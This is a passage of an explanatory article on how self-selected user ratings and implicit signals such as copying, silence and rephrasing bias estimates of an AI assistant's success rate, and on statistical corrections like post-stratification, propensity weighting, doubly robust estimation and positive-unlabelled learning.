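A random sample avoids this problem because its correlation shrinks as the population grows. For N tasks, its typical size is about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 tasks and 0.001 for a million. There is no reason to expect the correlation in voluntary ratings to shrink. With 10,000 tasks, the error in the running example is 17 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, and with a million it is 172 times.

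A higher response rate doesn't reliably reduce the bias either. Suppose a more prominent button raises both response rates fivefold, to 10% and 50%. The quantity factor falls from 5.2 to 2.1, but the correlation strengthens from −0.17 to −0.42, so the positive share stays at 44%. Prompting people to respond reduces the bias only if it brings the two rates closer together.

The ratings alone are not enough to estimate ρ, because every rated task has R = 1 and a correlation requires R to vary. Estimating it requires knowing the true average from another source, as an election result provides for a poll. From a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. Even with a correlation this small, a self-selected sample of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as a random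 sample of about 400.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official US figures on first COVID-19 doses. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited with much more care, was off by 4.2 points. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German vaccination surveys also missed the official rate by more than chance would explain.

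The same thing happens with ratings of AI systems. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had graded every response, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and analysed these samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the share of 95% confidence intervals containing the true average fell well below 95%. Prediction-powered inference, which combines automatic grades for every task with a correction learned from the human-graded ones, didn't remove the bias, because the correction came from the same skewed sample.

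*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, objects that the correlation in Meng's framework leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias, such as people misunderstanding a question, and can't show whether a survey is fit for tracking trends. The point about trends is fair in principle, because a survey that is always wrong by the same amount still tracks changes correctly. But the vaccine surveys' errors grew from a few points in January 2021 to the figures above by May.

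### When two versions can be compared

Companies often care less about the exact success rate than about whether a new version is better than the old one. They can learn this from biased ratings if κ is the same for both versions. The odds among ratings are the true odds divided by κ, so dividing the new version's odds by the old version's cancels κ and leaves the true odds ratio.

Suppose a new version satisfies 85% of users instead of 80%, and the response rates are still 2% for satisfied users and 10% for dissatisfied ones. Over 10,000 tasks, it receives 170 thumbs-up and 150 thumbs-down. The odds of a positive rating rise from 0.8 to 1.13 and the true odds of satisfaction rise from 4 to 5.67, both by a factor of 1.42. But the positive share of ratings rises nearly nine percentage points, from 44% to 53%, when the real improvement is five. Converting the odds ratio into a difference in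 success rates requires the old version's true success rate, which can't be calculated from the ratings alone.

Epidemiologists have long relied on this property in case-control studies, where they choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit. The share of sick people in such a study therefore can't be used to estimate the share in the population. The odds ratio doesn't depend on the share in the study, and *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) gives this as the main reason for using it with such data. Voluntary ratings resemble a case-control study, except that users decide for themselves whether to be included.

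The comparison is biased when κ differs between the versions, because the observed odds ratio is then the true one multiplied by the old κ over the new κ. If the new version ships with a redesigned panel that makes complaining easier, and κ rises from 5 to 8, the better version will receive 170 thumbs-up and 240 thumbs-down. Its positive share will be 41%, and it will look worse than its predecessor. Any new κ above about 7.1 would reverse the comparison.

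Barnett, Lewis and colleagues (2017) worked through a medical case of this kind in *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias*. In a trial across 45 general practices, doctors in one group screened patients with osteoarthritis for anxiety and depression. Six months later, the odds of severe pain were 1.39 times as high in the screened group as in the control group. But doctors had recruited patients after learning which group their practice was in, and interviews suggested that some had left out patients who were likely to do well.

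To see how much this could matter, the researchers divided the observed odds ratio by a selection odds ratio, which compares how strongly each group's recruitment depended on the outcome. If the screening practices had under-recruited only patients with low pain, the selection ratio would be 1.52 and the corrected odds ratio 0.91, slightly in favour of screening. They considered that scenario extreme because doctors can't predict pain that well. A selection ratio of about 1.4 was enough to remove the apparent harm, and they thought a value of 1.2 to 1.4 was plausible. A product team can similarly calculate how much κ would have to differ between versions to cancel the observed improvement, then consider whether anything about the release could have caused that difference.

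Randomly assigning users to the two versions, with the same interface and over the same weeks, removes many reasons for κ to differ, but not those that come from the model itself. If the new version's failures are milder than the old one's, fewer dissatisfied users may complain, which would lower κ. The overall κ is also an average over task types, so it can shift if the new version improves mainly on the tasks whose users respond most. Comparing the versions within each task type guards against this but leaves smaller counts in each comparison. Even the full counts above give a wide 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.42, from about 1.05 to 1.92.

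### A correction that assumes how users respond

Morandi and Viswanathan, who estimated 83% quality from 34% positive ratings, also tested several ways of estimating q itself. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. They took 20,000 answers and counted scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which gave a true rate of 62.5%. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who always rated honestly when they responded. An algorithm sorted the prompts into 18 topics, and for each topic the simulator drew a response rate of 2% to 12% for satisfied users and a reporting ratio of 1 to 10.

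| Method | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | 26% | none given |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | none given |
| Bayesian, equal response rates within each topic | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Bayesian, the same two response rates for every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Bayesian, separate rates per topic, weak priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Bayesian, separate rates per topic, informed priors | 55% | 38% to 72% |

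Inverse-probability weighting, which weights each rating in proportion to how rare ratings are for its topic, corrected the mix of topics but not the difference in response rates within each topic. The first Bayesian model in the table assumed there was no such difference, and its estimate was off by about as much. The estimate from the model with shared response rates was off in the opposite direction, as were the results of the equations for coding and writing when one group was a fifth more willing to respond.

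The fifth method accounted for everything the simulator did, but it had only two counts per topic to estimate three unknowns, and almost no other information. The informed version had the same structure plus two priors, which are assumptions about likely values that a Bayesian model combines with the data. One centred the response rate of satisfied users on 7%, and the other centred κ on 2.5, both with wide spreads. The priors supplied the missing third piece of information for each topic. Morandi and Viswanathan put no informative prior on quality, because that would have assumed the answer.

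The informed model and the one assuming equal response rates predicted the feedback counts almost equally well on a standard test, although the second missed the true success rate by 26 points. A team choosing between them by their fit to the ratings would have had no good reason to prefer the more accurate one.

In 50 simulated rounds of feedback, the informed model's 95% interval always contained the true rate, but the intervals were typically 40 points wide and the priors suited the simulator. The simulator drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from 2% to 12%, whose midpoint is 7%, and Morandi and Viswanathan write that they calibrated the prior for these rates on data representative of the simulator. The prior for κ was also close to the values that the simulator used. When the researchers removed the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the informed model missed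 by 12.5 points and the plain average by 2.5, because the model kept correcting for a bias that was no longer there.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company take its priors from its product's dashboard, setting κ to the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. They acknowledge that this shortcut assumes a success rate near 50%, but argue that the priors are wide enough to cover the error for any rate between 30% and 70%, which they consider a generous range for commercial products. In the running example, the shortcut gives κ = 200/160 = 1.25, and putting that into the formula for q gives exactly 50%, as it would for any set of ratings. The true rate of 80% is outside their range, as is the 83% in the deployment they cite. If unhappy users' readiness to respond explained all of that deployment's gap, κ would have to be about 9.5.

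The estimate also covers only part of the traffic, because the researchers treated the 49% of answers that fitted no topic as noise and dropped them. They argue that forcing odd prompts into topics would have made the estimates worse, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same when they changed how they did the sorting. But a company that dropped such answers would have no estimate for its less typical requests, which may well fail more often.

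They advise varying the priors to see whether the answer changes. In the running example, their default κ of 2.5 gives a success rate of 67%, but moving κ across the range they treat as typical, from about 1.4 to 4.6, moves the estimate from 53% to 79%. To narrow that range, the company would have to measure κ on its own product by finding out how a random sample of tasks turned out.

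## Deciding what a user's silence means

In the running example, the worst-case bounds (1.6% and 98%) and the plain average (44%) differ only in how they treat the 9,640 unrated tasks.

### Four ways to code silence

| Silent tasks count as | Calculation | Success rate | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 160 / 10,000 | 1.6% | every satisfied user responds |
| Successes | (160 + 9,640) / 10,000 | 98% | every dissatisfied user responds |
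| Missing | 160 / 360 | 44% | both groups respond equally often |
| Unlabelled | depends on a model of who responds | no single figure | that model is right |

The true rate is 80%, so the first three codings are badly wrong, though each suits some other product. Counting silence as failure is reasonable when success almost always leaves a record. If an assistant drafts expense claims and employees must press "submit" to use them, most drafts that nobody submits have failed. Counting silence as success is reasonable when a failure deprives users of something they can recover only by complaining. A customer whose refund never arrives will usually write again, while someone who gets a dull recipe will not. Treating silent tasks as missing makes sense when the developer chooses whose outcomes to record, for instance by surveying a random sample of users, nearly all of whom reply.

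An analyst can treat tasks that received no feedback as unlabelled, rather than as successes or failures, and use a model to estimate how likely it is that each one satisfied the user. This estimate requires assumptions about which users give feedback.

A coding that gets the success rate wrong can still be useful for comparing versions. With silence counted as failure, the measured success rate is q × r1, which is proportional to the true rate as long as satisfied users respond equally often to both versions. If a new version satisfies 85% of users instead of 80%, thumbs-up rise from 1.6% of tasks to 1.7%, the same proportional increase. This comparison doesn't depend on the reporting ratio κ, so a redesigned panel that makes only complaining easier would not distort it. But the difference is so small that the company would need about 250,000 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting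 it. Detecting the fall in thumbs-down, from 2% of tasks to 1.5%, takes only about 11,000 tasks per version, but that comparison is misleading if the new panel changes how readily people complain.

### What silence revealed on eBay

Silence is more informative when most people respond. In 2002, buyers and sellers on the auction site eBay could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and most did. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006 working paper; published in *Management Science*, 2008) analysed 51,062 auctions of rare coins. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of that feedback was positive. Dropping the silent buyers or counting them as satisfied gives a satisfaction rate of 99%, while counting them as dissatisfied gives 67%.

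Dellarocas and Wood assumed that each trader had a good, mediocre or bad experience and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. Buyers' ratings alone would not have been enough to estimate satisfaction, for the same reason that thumbs ratings are not. But the buyer and the seller could both rate each sale, so one's feedback provides information about the other's silence.

A simplified case with only good and bad outcomes shows how. Suppose sellers leave 720 positive and 100 negative ratings on 1,000 sales. Where the seller was positive, 504 buyers leave a positive rating and 18 a negative one. Where the seller was negative, 40 buyers are positive and 10 negative. Let a be the response rate of satisfied buyers and b that of dissatisfied buyers, and assume that neither depends on what the seller did. Dividing each count by its response rate must then give back all the buyers in each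 group:

504/a + 18/b = 720

40/a + 10/b = 100

The equations have only one solution because the two traders' experiences are related, with unhappy sellers more often having unhappy buyers. In that solution, satisfied buyers leave a rating 80% of the time (a) and dissatisfied buyers 20% of the time (b). If buyers left 640 positive ratings across 1,000 sales, 800 of them must have been satisfied. That is 80% of buyers, even though 94% of their ratings were positive.

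For the coin auctions, the simpler of Dellarocas and Wood's main models estimated that 81.5% of buyers were satisfied, 17.4% mildly dissatisfied and 1.1% very dissatisfied, with response rates of 82%, 2% and 41% respectively. The two dissatisfied groups together had a response rate of about 4%, so κ was about 0.05, compared with 5 in the running example.

A more detailed model used the timing of feedback to account for the influence of one trader's rating on the other's. After a positive rating from the seller, satisfied buyers were 3.3 times as quick to leave one in return, while mildly dissatisfied buyers became about a third as likely to report their disappointment at any given time. Very dissatisfied buyers became quicker to complain, presumably because a seller who had already left a rating could no longer retaliate. The model's estimate of buyer satisfaction was 78.9%.

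These estimates are far more believable than 99%, but nobody checked them by asking buyers. The detailed model infers about 10,000 mildly dissatisfied buyers from data with only 163 neutral ratings. Much of the evidence comes from sales where both traders stayed silent, which made up 11.8% of the total. If the silences were unrelated, the expected figure would be 7.3%. The simpler model attributes the excess to shared disappointment, but the same pattern would appear if neither trader bothered to rate sales of cheap coins. Dellarocas and Wood also warn that their method fails if people misreport strategically, for example when a disappointed buyer returns a seller's praise to stay on good terms.

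In 2015 the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed a simpler measure for eBay sellers, which divides a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those that received no rating. For all the coin auctions together, this gives the 67% above. They found that people who had bought from sellers with higher scores were more likely to buy on eBay again, and an experiment that favoured such sellers in search results also pointed to a benefit. This evidence from outside the ratings, which Dellarocas and Wood did not have, supports using the score to rank sellers but not to estimate how many buyers were satisfied. Even the ranking assumes that satisfied buyers are equally willing to rate every seller, and Dellarocas and Wood found them somewhat less willing to rate sellers who already had high feedback scores.

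Either method is difficult to apply to an AI assistant because so few users respond. The simpler eBay model estimated that only about 45% of silent buyers were satisfied, compared with 82% of all buyers, so silence was a strong warning. In the running example, 81% of silent users were satisfied (7,840 of 9,640), compared with 80% of all users, so the analyst can infer almost nothing about a particular task from the user's silence.

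The method of Dellarocas and Wood also needs a second person who experiences the result, and a chat assistant usually has only one user. Some tasks do involve a second person, such as a colleague who reviews a developer's patch or a customer who receives an email that a support agent drafted with AI. That person's verdict could replace the seller's feedback if it is related to the user's outcome and neither person's decision to respond affects the other's. A company can more easily copy the test on later behaviour, though people stop using a product for many reasons besides bad answers.

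### When leaving is a good sign

Search engines faced the problem of silent users long before chat assistants did. Someone who looks up the weather can read the forecast on the results page and leave, but analysts generally took the lack of a click as a sign of failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) uses the term "good abandonment" for searches where the results page meets the user's need without a click or another search.

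"Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search" sampled Google searches after which the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. The researchers judged from each search's wording whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The share that could be answered this way ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States. These figures are upper bounds on good abandonment, which is when users leave because the results page gave them what they needed. A search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport counted, for example, even though Google's page didn't contain the fare. When the researchers looked at the actual pages, they judged that Google had clearly or possibly answered 56% of the answerable searches on computers and 70% of those on phones, though they still had to guess what each user had wanted.

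Generative systems make good abandonment more likely because the answer is usually all the user came for. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that users may leave as soon as they have the answer, without giving positive feedback.

In 2016, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, asked searchers directly. Sixty people did five small tasks on a phone, such as converting a measurement or finding a sports score, and rated their satisfaction after each. The researchers also had crowd workers judge a larger set of real searches from screenshots. They then tested how often different rules correctly classified searches without a click:

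| Rule for searches without a click | 461 searches, rated by the searchers | 3,489 searches, judged by crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 68% | 55% |
| Succeeded unless the user rephrased | 61% | 53% |
| Classifier using searches, timing and gestures | 75% | 68% |

The first rule does fairly well in the small study only because 68% of those searches had failed. It would do worse on the data in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), collected at Microsoft, where search results increasingly include AI-written answers. Trained judges reviewed whole search sessions, including video recordings, and found that 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click had succeeded and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click had failed. A rule based on clicks would misclassify all of these. The researchers deliberately included extra sessions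 that were hard to interpret, so neither percentage describes ordinary traffic.

### How each trace can mislead

When silence alone is not very informative, an analyst can look at what silent users did. Hwang and colleagues found that searches without a click were more likely to have succeeded when users spent time on the results page, seldom scanned far down it, did not scroll immediately and did not rephrase the query in a way that suggested a struggle. None of these signs was enough alone. A user who reads for a long time, for example, may be absorbing an answer or failing to find one. In the study by Williams and colleagues, total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, while measures of time spent viewing direct answers had a weak positive one.

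Copying is an unreliable sign that a chat assistant's answer was good, because people often copy an answer before testing it. One person told Sharma and colleagues about copying and pasting "without thinking about the feedback", and two others described similar habits. A user may also copy a broken answer into another assistant to fix it. Someone who only wanted to know a date has no reason to copy even a good answer.

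Keeping an edit is better evidence because the user has had time to find problems. How much better it is depends on how long the company waits before checking. The faulty invoice patch would have counted as kept for three weeks, until the customer in Samoa complained. Developers also delete good code when a feature is cancelled, and they sometimes keep an edit only after rewriting half of it.

Rephrasing often means that the first answer didn't meet the need, according to *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*. Of the signals Williams and colleagues tested with 60 participants, rephrasing had the strongest correlation with dissatisfaction (0.35). But participants rated whole tasks, and the researchers labelled every search before the last one as unsatisfying, which created part of this correlation. The correlation with crowd workers' judgements was 0.15, and those workers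 could also see the next search. The absence of rephrasing is a poor sign of success. Only 45% of the participants' searches that the second rule in the table classified as successful actually were. With a chat assistant, a follow-up request doesn't always mean failure either, because a user who likes a draft may ask for a shorter version.

A user redoing the work elsewhere is clear evidence of failure, but a chat website usually has no record of it. A code editor with a built-in assistant can record that a developer replaced the assistant's code ten minutes later.

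The product can also create or remove traces. Williams and colleagues mostly left out signals that the search engine controls, such as whether the page contained a weather box. Including them raised accuracy from 75% to 78% in the small study, but a search engine optimised for that score could learn to show weather boxes everywhere. Hwang and colleagues don't use their measure in experiments where the new version changes which traces they can record. If a chat company adds a copy button to every answer, users will probably copy more even if the answers are no better.

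Combining traces helps, but leaves many errors. On searches without a click, Hwang and colleagues' method had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for an older rule. If a classifier is right about 68% of successes and 68% of failures, it will label 61% of tasks successful when the true rate is 80% (0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 32%), and 63% when the true rate is 85%. A 5-point improvement therefore appears as about 2 points. An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can reverse this calculation to estimate the true rate, but those error rates have to be measured on tasks with known outcomes, and a new interface may change them.

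Hwang and colleagues also compared their measure with sessions per user, which reflects how often users came back, in 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly. The two moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one. In the other four, their measure did not change significantly. Agreement was strongest for changes to the ranking or presentation of results. In a separate ranking experiment, clicks rose but predicted good abandonment fell, leaving no significant overall gain. The team decided to keep working on the change, although clicks alone would have supported releasing it at once.

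### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on examples known to be positive and examples whose class is unknown. It suits a product that records when users copy an answer but gets no ratings. Copied answers count as positive, and all others are unlabelled, because a user may have been satisfied with an answer without copying it.

In the simplest version, every satisfied user has the same probability c of copying, and dissatisfied users never copy. For a prompt and response X,

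P(copied | X) = c × P(Y = 1 | X)

A model trained to predict copying will therefore rank answers correctly even if the analyst doesn't know c. Dividing its predictions by c gives probabilities of satisfaction. The same calculation works for thumbs-up in the running example. Users give a thumbs-up on 1.6% of tasks, and c is the 2% response rate of satisfied users, so the estimated satisfaction rate is 80%. An analyst who guessed that c was 4% would get 40% and couldn't detect the mistake from the count of thumbs-up.

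Wang and colleagues object that c is rarely the same for all answers. People copy good factual answers into their notes but rarely copy a conversational reply, even one they enjoyed. Suppose factual answers satisfy 70% of users, of whom 40% copy, and conversational replies satisfy 90%, of whom 5% copy. Users would then copy 28% of factual answers and 4.5% of conversational replies, so a model that predicts copying would score factual answers about six times as high, even though they satisfy fewer users.

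### How ImplicitRM works

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to train a reward model when the tendency to copy varies. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if the answer is satisfying and the user is "active", meaning inclined to act on a good answer of that kind. Writing T = 1 for an active user and T = 0 for a passive one, the observed action is Y × T. The user's satisfaction and tendency to act define four groups, but only one of them produces a copy. Given the prompt and response, the method treats satisfaction and the tendency to act as independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the size of each group. The table does this for two products that both have a copy rate of 12%:

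| Group | Copies the answer? | 60% satisfied, 20% active | 24% satisfied, 50% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and active | Yes | 12% | 12% |
| Dissatisfied and active | No | 8% | 38% |
| Satisfied and passive | No | 48% | 12% |
| Dissatisfied and passive | No | 32% | 38% |

ImplicitRM uses two small neural networks on top of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The preference model estimates the probability that an answer satisfies the user, and the propensity model estimates the probability that the user is active. Training repeats the following steps:

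1. Both models make their estimates for a batch of answers.
2. The method assigns each copied answer to the satisfied and active group, and divides each uncopied answer among the other three groups in proportion to their estimated probabilities.
3. It holds those shares fixed and trains the preference model to predict the total share in the two satisfied groups.
4. It trains the propensity model to predict the total share in the two active groups, then moves to the next batch with the updated models.

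For the first product in the table, an uncopied answer has a 55% chance (48/88) of having satisfied the user, so the preference model treats it as 55% success and 45% failure. For the second product, the chance is 14% (12/88).

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with known quality or safety labels, hiding the labels and simulating copies. The next table compares the methods by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. "Best alternative" is the highest score among 14 other methods, including several for positive-unlabelled learning.

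| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers counted as failures | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best alternative | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer counting every uncopied answer as a failure, and several older methods also avoid doing that. ImplicitRM improves only modestly on those methods, and an alternative had lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's lead over counting uncopied answers as failures was largest when few satisfied users copied answers. On UltraFeedback, its R² was higher by about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users copied and by 0.10 when 90% did.

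The researchers also used the reward models to train two language models to refuse harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, one of them gave safe answers 93% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best alternative, and 84% with a reward model that had learned from uncopied answers as failures.

### What the theorem leaves open

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew every user's true preference. The proof assumes that the estimated group probabilities are correct, but it doesn't show that training will produce correct ones. The estimates come from the preference and propensity models, which are still being trained, and correct estimates already require knowing how likely each answer is to satisfy the user.

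The two products with a 12% copy rate show why it might not. Suppose the starting estimate is that 60% of users are satisfied and 20% are active. The 12% who copied count fully as satisfied, and the 88% who didn't count as 55% satisfied, so the training target is 12% + 48% = 60%, the same as the starting estimate. Starting from 24% satisfied and 50% active, the same step gives 12% + 12% = 24%, which is also unchanged. Both estimates fit the copying data equally well, and more of that data from the same product would not help to choose between them.

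Even an estimate of 20% satisfied and 60% active would fit, because the formula treats the two models symmetrically. Real data contain many kinds of prompts and answers, and an analyst could rule out some explanations by restricting how satisfaction and activity vary across them, for instance by assuming that the tendency to copy depends only on the prompt. ImplicitRM doesn't impose this restriction, and its two networks have the same inputs and structure.

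The experiments are weaker evidence on this point than they appear, because the users were simulated. Satisfied users always acted, and dissatisfied users acted half the time. The researchers then adjusted the share of satisfying answers with a recorded copy by hiding or revealing copies at random. Dissatisfied users never produced a copy whether they acted or not, so in effect every satisfying answer had the same chance of being copied, which is the uniform c that Wang and colleagues consider unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't test the case of factual answers and casual conversation that motivated the method.

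An experiment by Wang and colleagues seems to show that modelling the tendency to act matters. When they froze the propensity model, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that the tendency varies between answers, but a frozen model that had the overall level wrong could cause the same drop. The method also assumes that every copy means approval. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and give accidental clicks as an example. Copying without thinking is another.

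A company needs evidence beyond the copying data to choose between 60% and 24% satisfaction. It can check how often users copied answers that are known to have satisfied them. If they copied 20% of these answers, the 60% estimate fits, and if they copied 50%, the 24% estimate does. This check works only if the known cases are representative of all the answers that satisfied users. Developers who confirm that a piece of code works, for example, may be unusually likely to have copied it.

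Even if dissatisfied users never copy, a randomised test of a more prominent copy button gives only a minimum for the share of users who are satisfied. If copying rises from 12% to 24%, perhaps 60% of users are satisfied and 40% of them now copy, or perhaps 24% are satisfied and all of them now copy. A rise to 30% would rule out the second explanation, but it would still allow any satisfaction rate from 30% to 100%.

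Asking users is more direct. Among 20 randomly chosen users who didn't copy, about 11 should be satisfied under the first explanation and about 3 under the second. Even a sample this small would usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart, if nearly everyone answers.

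## Reweighting ratings and filling in missing ones

A company can try to correct for missing ratings before it asks anyone for new ones. It can weight the ratings it has so that they match the full log, or it can predict the ratings that users who gave none would have given. Survey statisticians have long used both methods for people who don't return questionnaires. Researchers later adapted them for recommender systems, which suggest songs, films or products.

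### Weighting by task type

Post-stratification is the survey term for the correction in the earlier missing-at-random example, which weights each task type's positive share by that type's share of all tasks. Suppose a log holds 5,000 coding tasks, of which 60% satisfied the user, and 5,000 writing tasks, of which 90% did. The true success rate is 75%. Users rate 6% of coding tasks and 1% of writing tasks, and within each type satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond:

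| | Coding | Writing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 180 | 45 | 225 |
| Thumbs-down | 120 | 5 | 125 |
| Positive share | 60% | 90% | 64% |

The raw figure is 64% because 300 of the 350 ratings are from coding. Weighting each type correctly, at one half, gives the true figure of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%.

Now suppose that dissatisfied users are 3.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied users with the same type of task, while the overall response rates stay at 6% and 1%:

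| | Coding | Writing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 90 | 36 | 126 |
| Thumbs-down | 210 | 14 | 224 |
| Positive share | 30% | 72% | 36% |

Post-stratification now gives 51%, which is better than 36% but still 24 points too low. This is because, as in Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, the weights can't remove the excess of complaints within each type. Adding more features, such as account age, helps only if they explain why dissatisfied users respond more.

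Weighting can even make an estimate worse. Suppose the success rates were swapped, so that coding satisfied 90% of users and writing 60%, and dissatisfied users were twice as likely to respond. The raw share would be 76%, almost exactly right, because the surplus of coding ratings raises it about as much as the surplus of complaints lowers it. Post-stratification corrects only for the surplus of coding ratings, so the estimate would drop to 62%.

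### Giving each rating its own weight

An analyst who wants to use many features at once will soon run out of ratings per group. The usual alternative is to train a model that predicts each task's propensity, the probability that its outcome is recorded given its known features X. Inverse propensity weighting then divides each rating by its propensity:

estimated q = (1/N) × Σ R × Y / e(X)

The sum runs over all N tasks. R is 1 for a rated task and 0 for an unrated one, so unrated tasks add nothing. Y is the outcome and e(X) is the propensity. A satisfied user whose task had a 1% chance of a rating counts as 100 satisfied users, herself and 99 others who left no rating. In the first table above, each of the 180 coding thumbs-up counts for 16.7 tasks and each of the 45 writing thumbs-up counts for 100, for a total of 3,000 + 4,500 = 7,500 satisfied users out of 10,000. With one propensity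 per task type, the method gives the same answer as post-stratification.

The formula is correct on average because a task with propensity e enters the sum with probability e and then counts 1/e times. It requires every propensity to be above zero. If a tenth of the tasks came through an interface without rating buttons, the formula would in effect count them all as failures, so the analyst has to leave them out of N.

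Very small propensities also make the estimate noisy. In the example, one writing user who changes their rating moves the estimate by one percentage point, while one coding user moves it by a sixth of a point. If users rated only 0.02% of writing tasks, the analyst could expect only one writing rating, with a weight of 5,000. The estimate would be about 80% if that user was satisfied and 30% if not. Such estimates would be right on average over many months, but any single month's estimate would be useless.

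Analysts limit the influence of a few heavily weighted ratings by clipping, which means raising every propensity below some floor to that floor. With a floor of 2%, each writing rating in the example counts for 50 tasks instead of 100. The plain formula then gives 52.5%, because the ratings now represent only half of the writing tasks. Dividing by the total of the weights (7,500) instead of by N, which is called self-normalised weighting, gives 70%. This is still five points too low, but the clipped estimate is less sensitive to a few writing users. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) derived an error bound for training with estimated propensities. The bound suggests that overestimating small propensities helps when the gain in stability exceeds the added bias.

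### Combining weights with predictions

The other route is to predict the missing outcomes. An analyst can train a model on the rated tasks to estimate m(X), the probability that a task with features X satisfied its user, and average m(X) over the whole log. The result is only as good as the predictions. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same average and uses the weighted ratings to correct it:

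estimated q = (1/N) × Σ [ m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / e(X) ]

The first term is the prediction, which exists for every task. The second exists only for rated tasks. It takes the amount by which the prediction missed the user's verdict and scales it up to stand for similar tasks without a rating. Applied to the first table, the estimator behaves like this:

| Predictions m(X) | Propensities e(X) | Estimate |
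|---|---|---|
| 80% for every task (wrong) | 6% coding, 1% writing (right) | 75% |
| 60% coding, 90% writing (right) | 3.5% for every task (wrong) | 75% |
| 80% for every task (wrong) | 3.5% for every task (wrong) | 64% |

In the top row, the predictions are 20 points too high for coding and 10 points too low for writing, which makes them 5 points too high overall. The correctly weighted misses remove that error. In the middle row, the predictions are right and the misses average out to zero within each type, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate if either model is correct, which *PUID* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes as the method's key advantage. When both models are wrong, the estimate in this example equals the raw average.

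*Rescuing double robustness* (2025) says the doubly robust guarantee requires that outcomes are missing at random given X and that every kind of task has some chance of being rated. The first condition fails in the second table, where dissatisfied users respond more. A prediction model trained on those ratings would learn success rates of 30% and 72%, and a propensity model would learn response rates of 6% and 1%. Both models would fit their data perfectly, but the doubly robust estimate would still be 51%, the same as post-stratification.

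Small propensities also remain a problem. *StableDR* (2022) points out that the bias and variance of doubly robust estimates can grow without limit as propensities approach zero. Predictions also tend to be worst for the kinds of task that users rarely rate, since the model was trained on few examples of them, and errors on those tasks get the largest weights.

### What recommender researchers found

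To test such corrections, researchers need ratings of items that people did not choose themselves. In 2009 Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel used a dataset from Yahoo's music service that includes such ratings. It has more than 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 users picked themselves, and 5,400 of these users also rated ten songs that Yahoo drew at random. The random songs received many more low ratings, because people mostly play and rate music they expect to like. A model that fits the ratings of chosen songs well can therefore be badly wrong about songs a user has never played, which are the ones it needs to predict.

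Schnabel and colleagues first showed that selectively missing ratings can reverse a comparison between two models. They artificially completed a table of film ratings, so that every true rating was known, then revealed about 5% of it, with low ratings much less likely to appear. One mock predictor gave five stars to some films that deserved one, and another gave five stars to some that deserved four. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. On the revealed ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked far better, because most of the one-star films it had misrated were missing. Inverse propensity weighting, using the known propensities, recovered both true errors to three decimal places.

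They then used the weights in training. An ordinary recommender model learns by reducing its average error on the ratings it has. The weighted version divides each error by the propensity of that rating, so that a mistake on a rarely observed kind of rating costs more. They tested it on the Yahoo songs and on a dataset they collected themselves, for which 290 paid participants browsed an online coat shop:

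| | Yahoo songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings for training | over 300,000, self-selected | 24 per person, self-selected |
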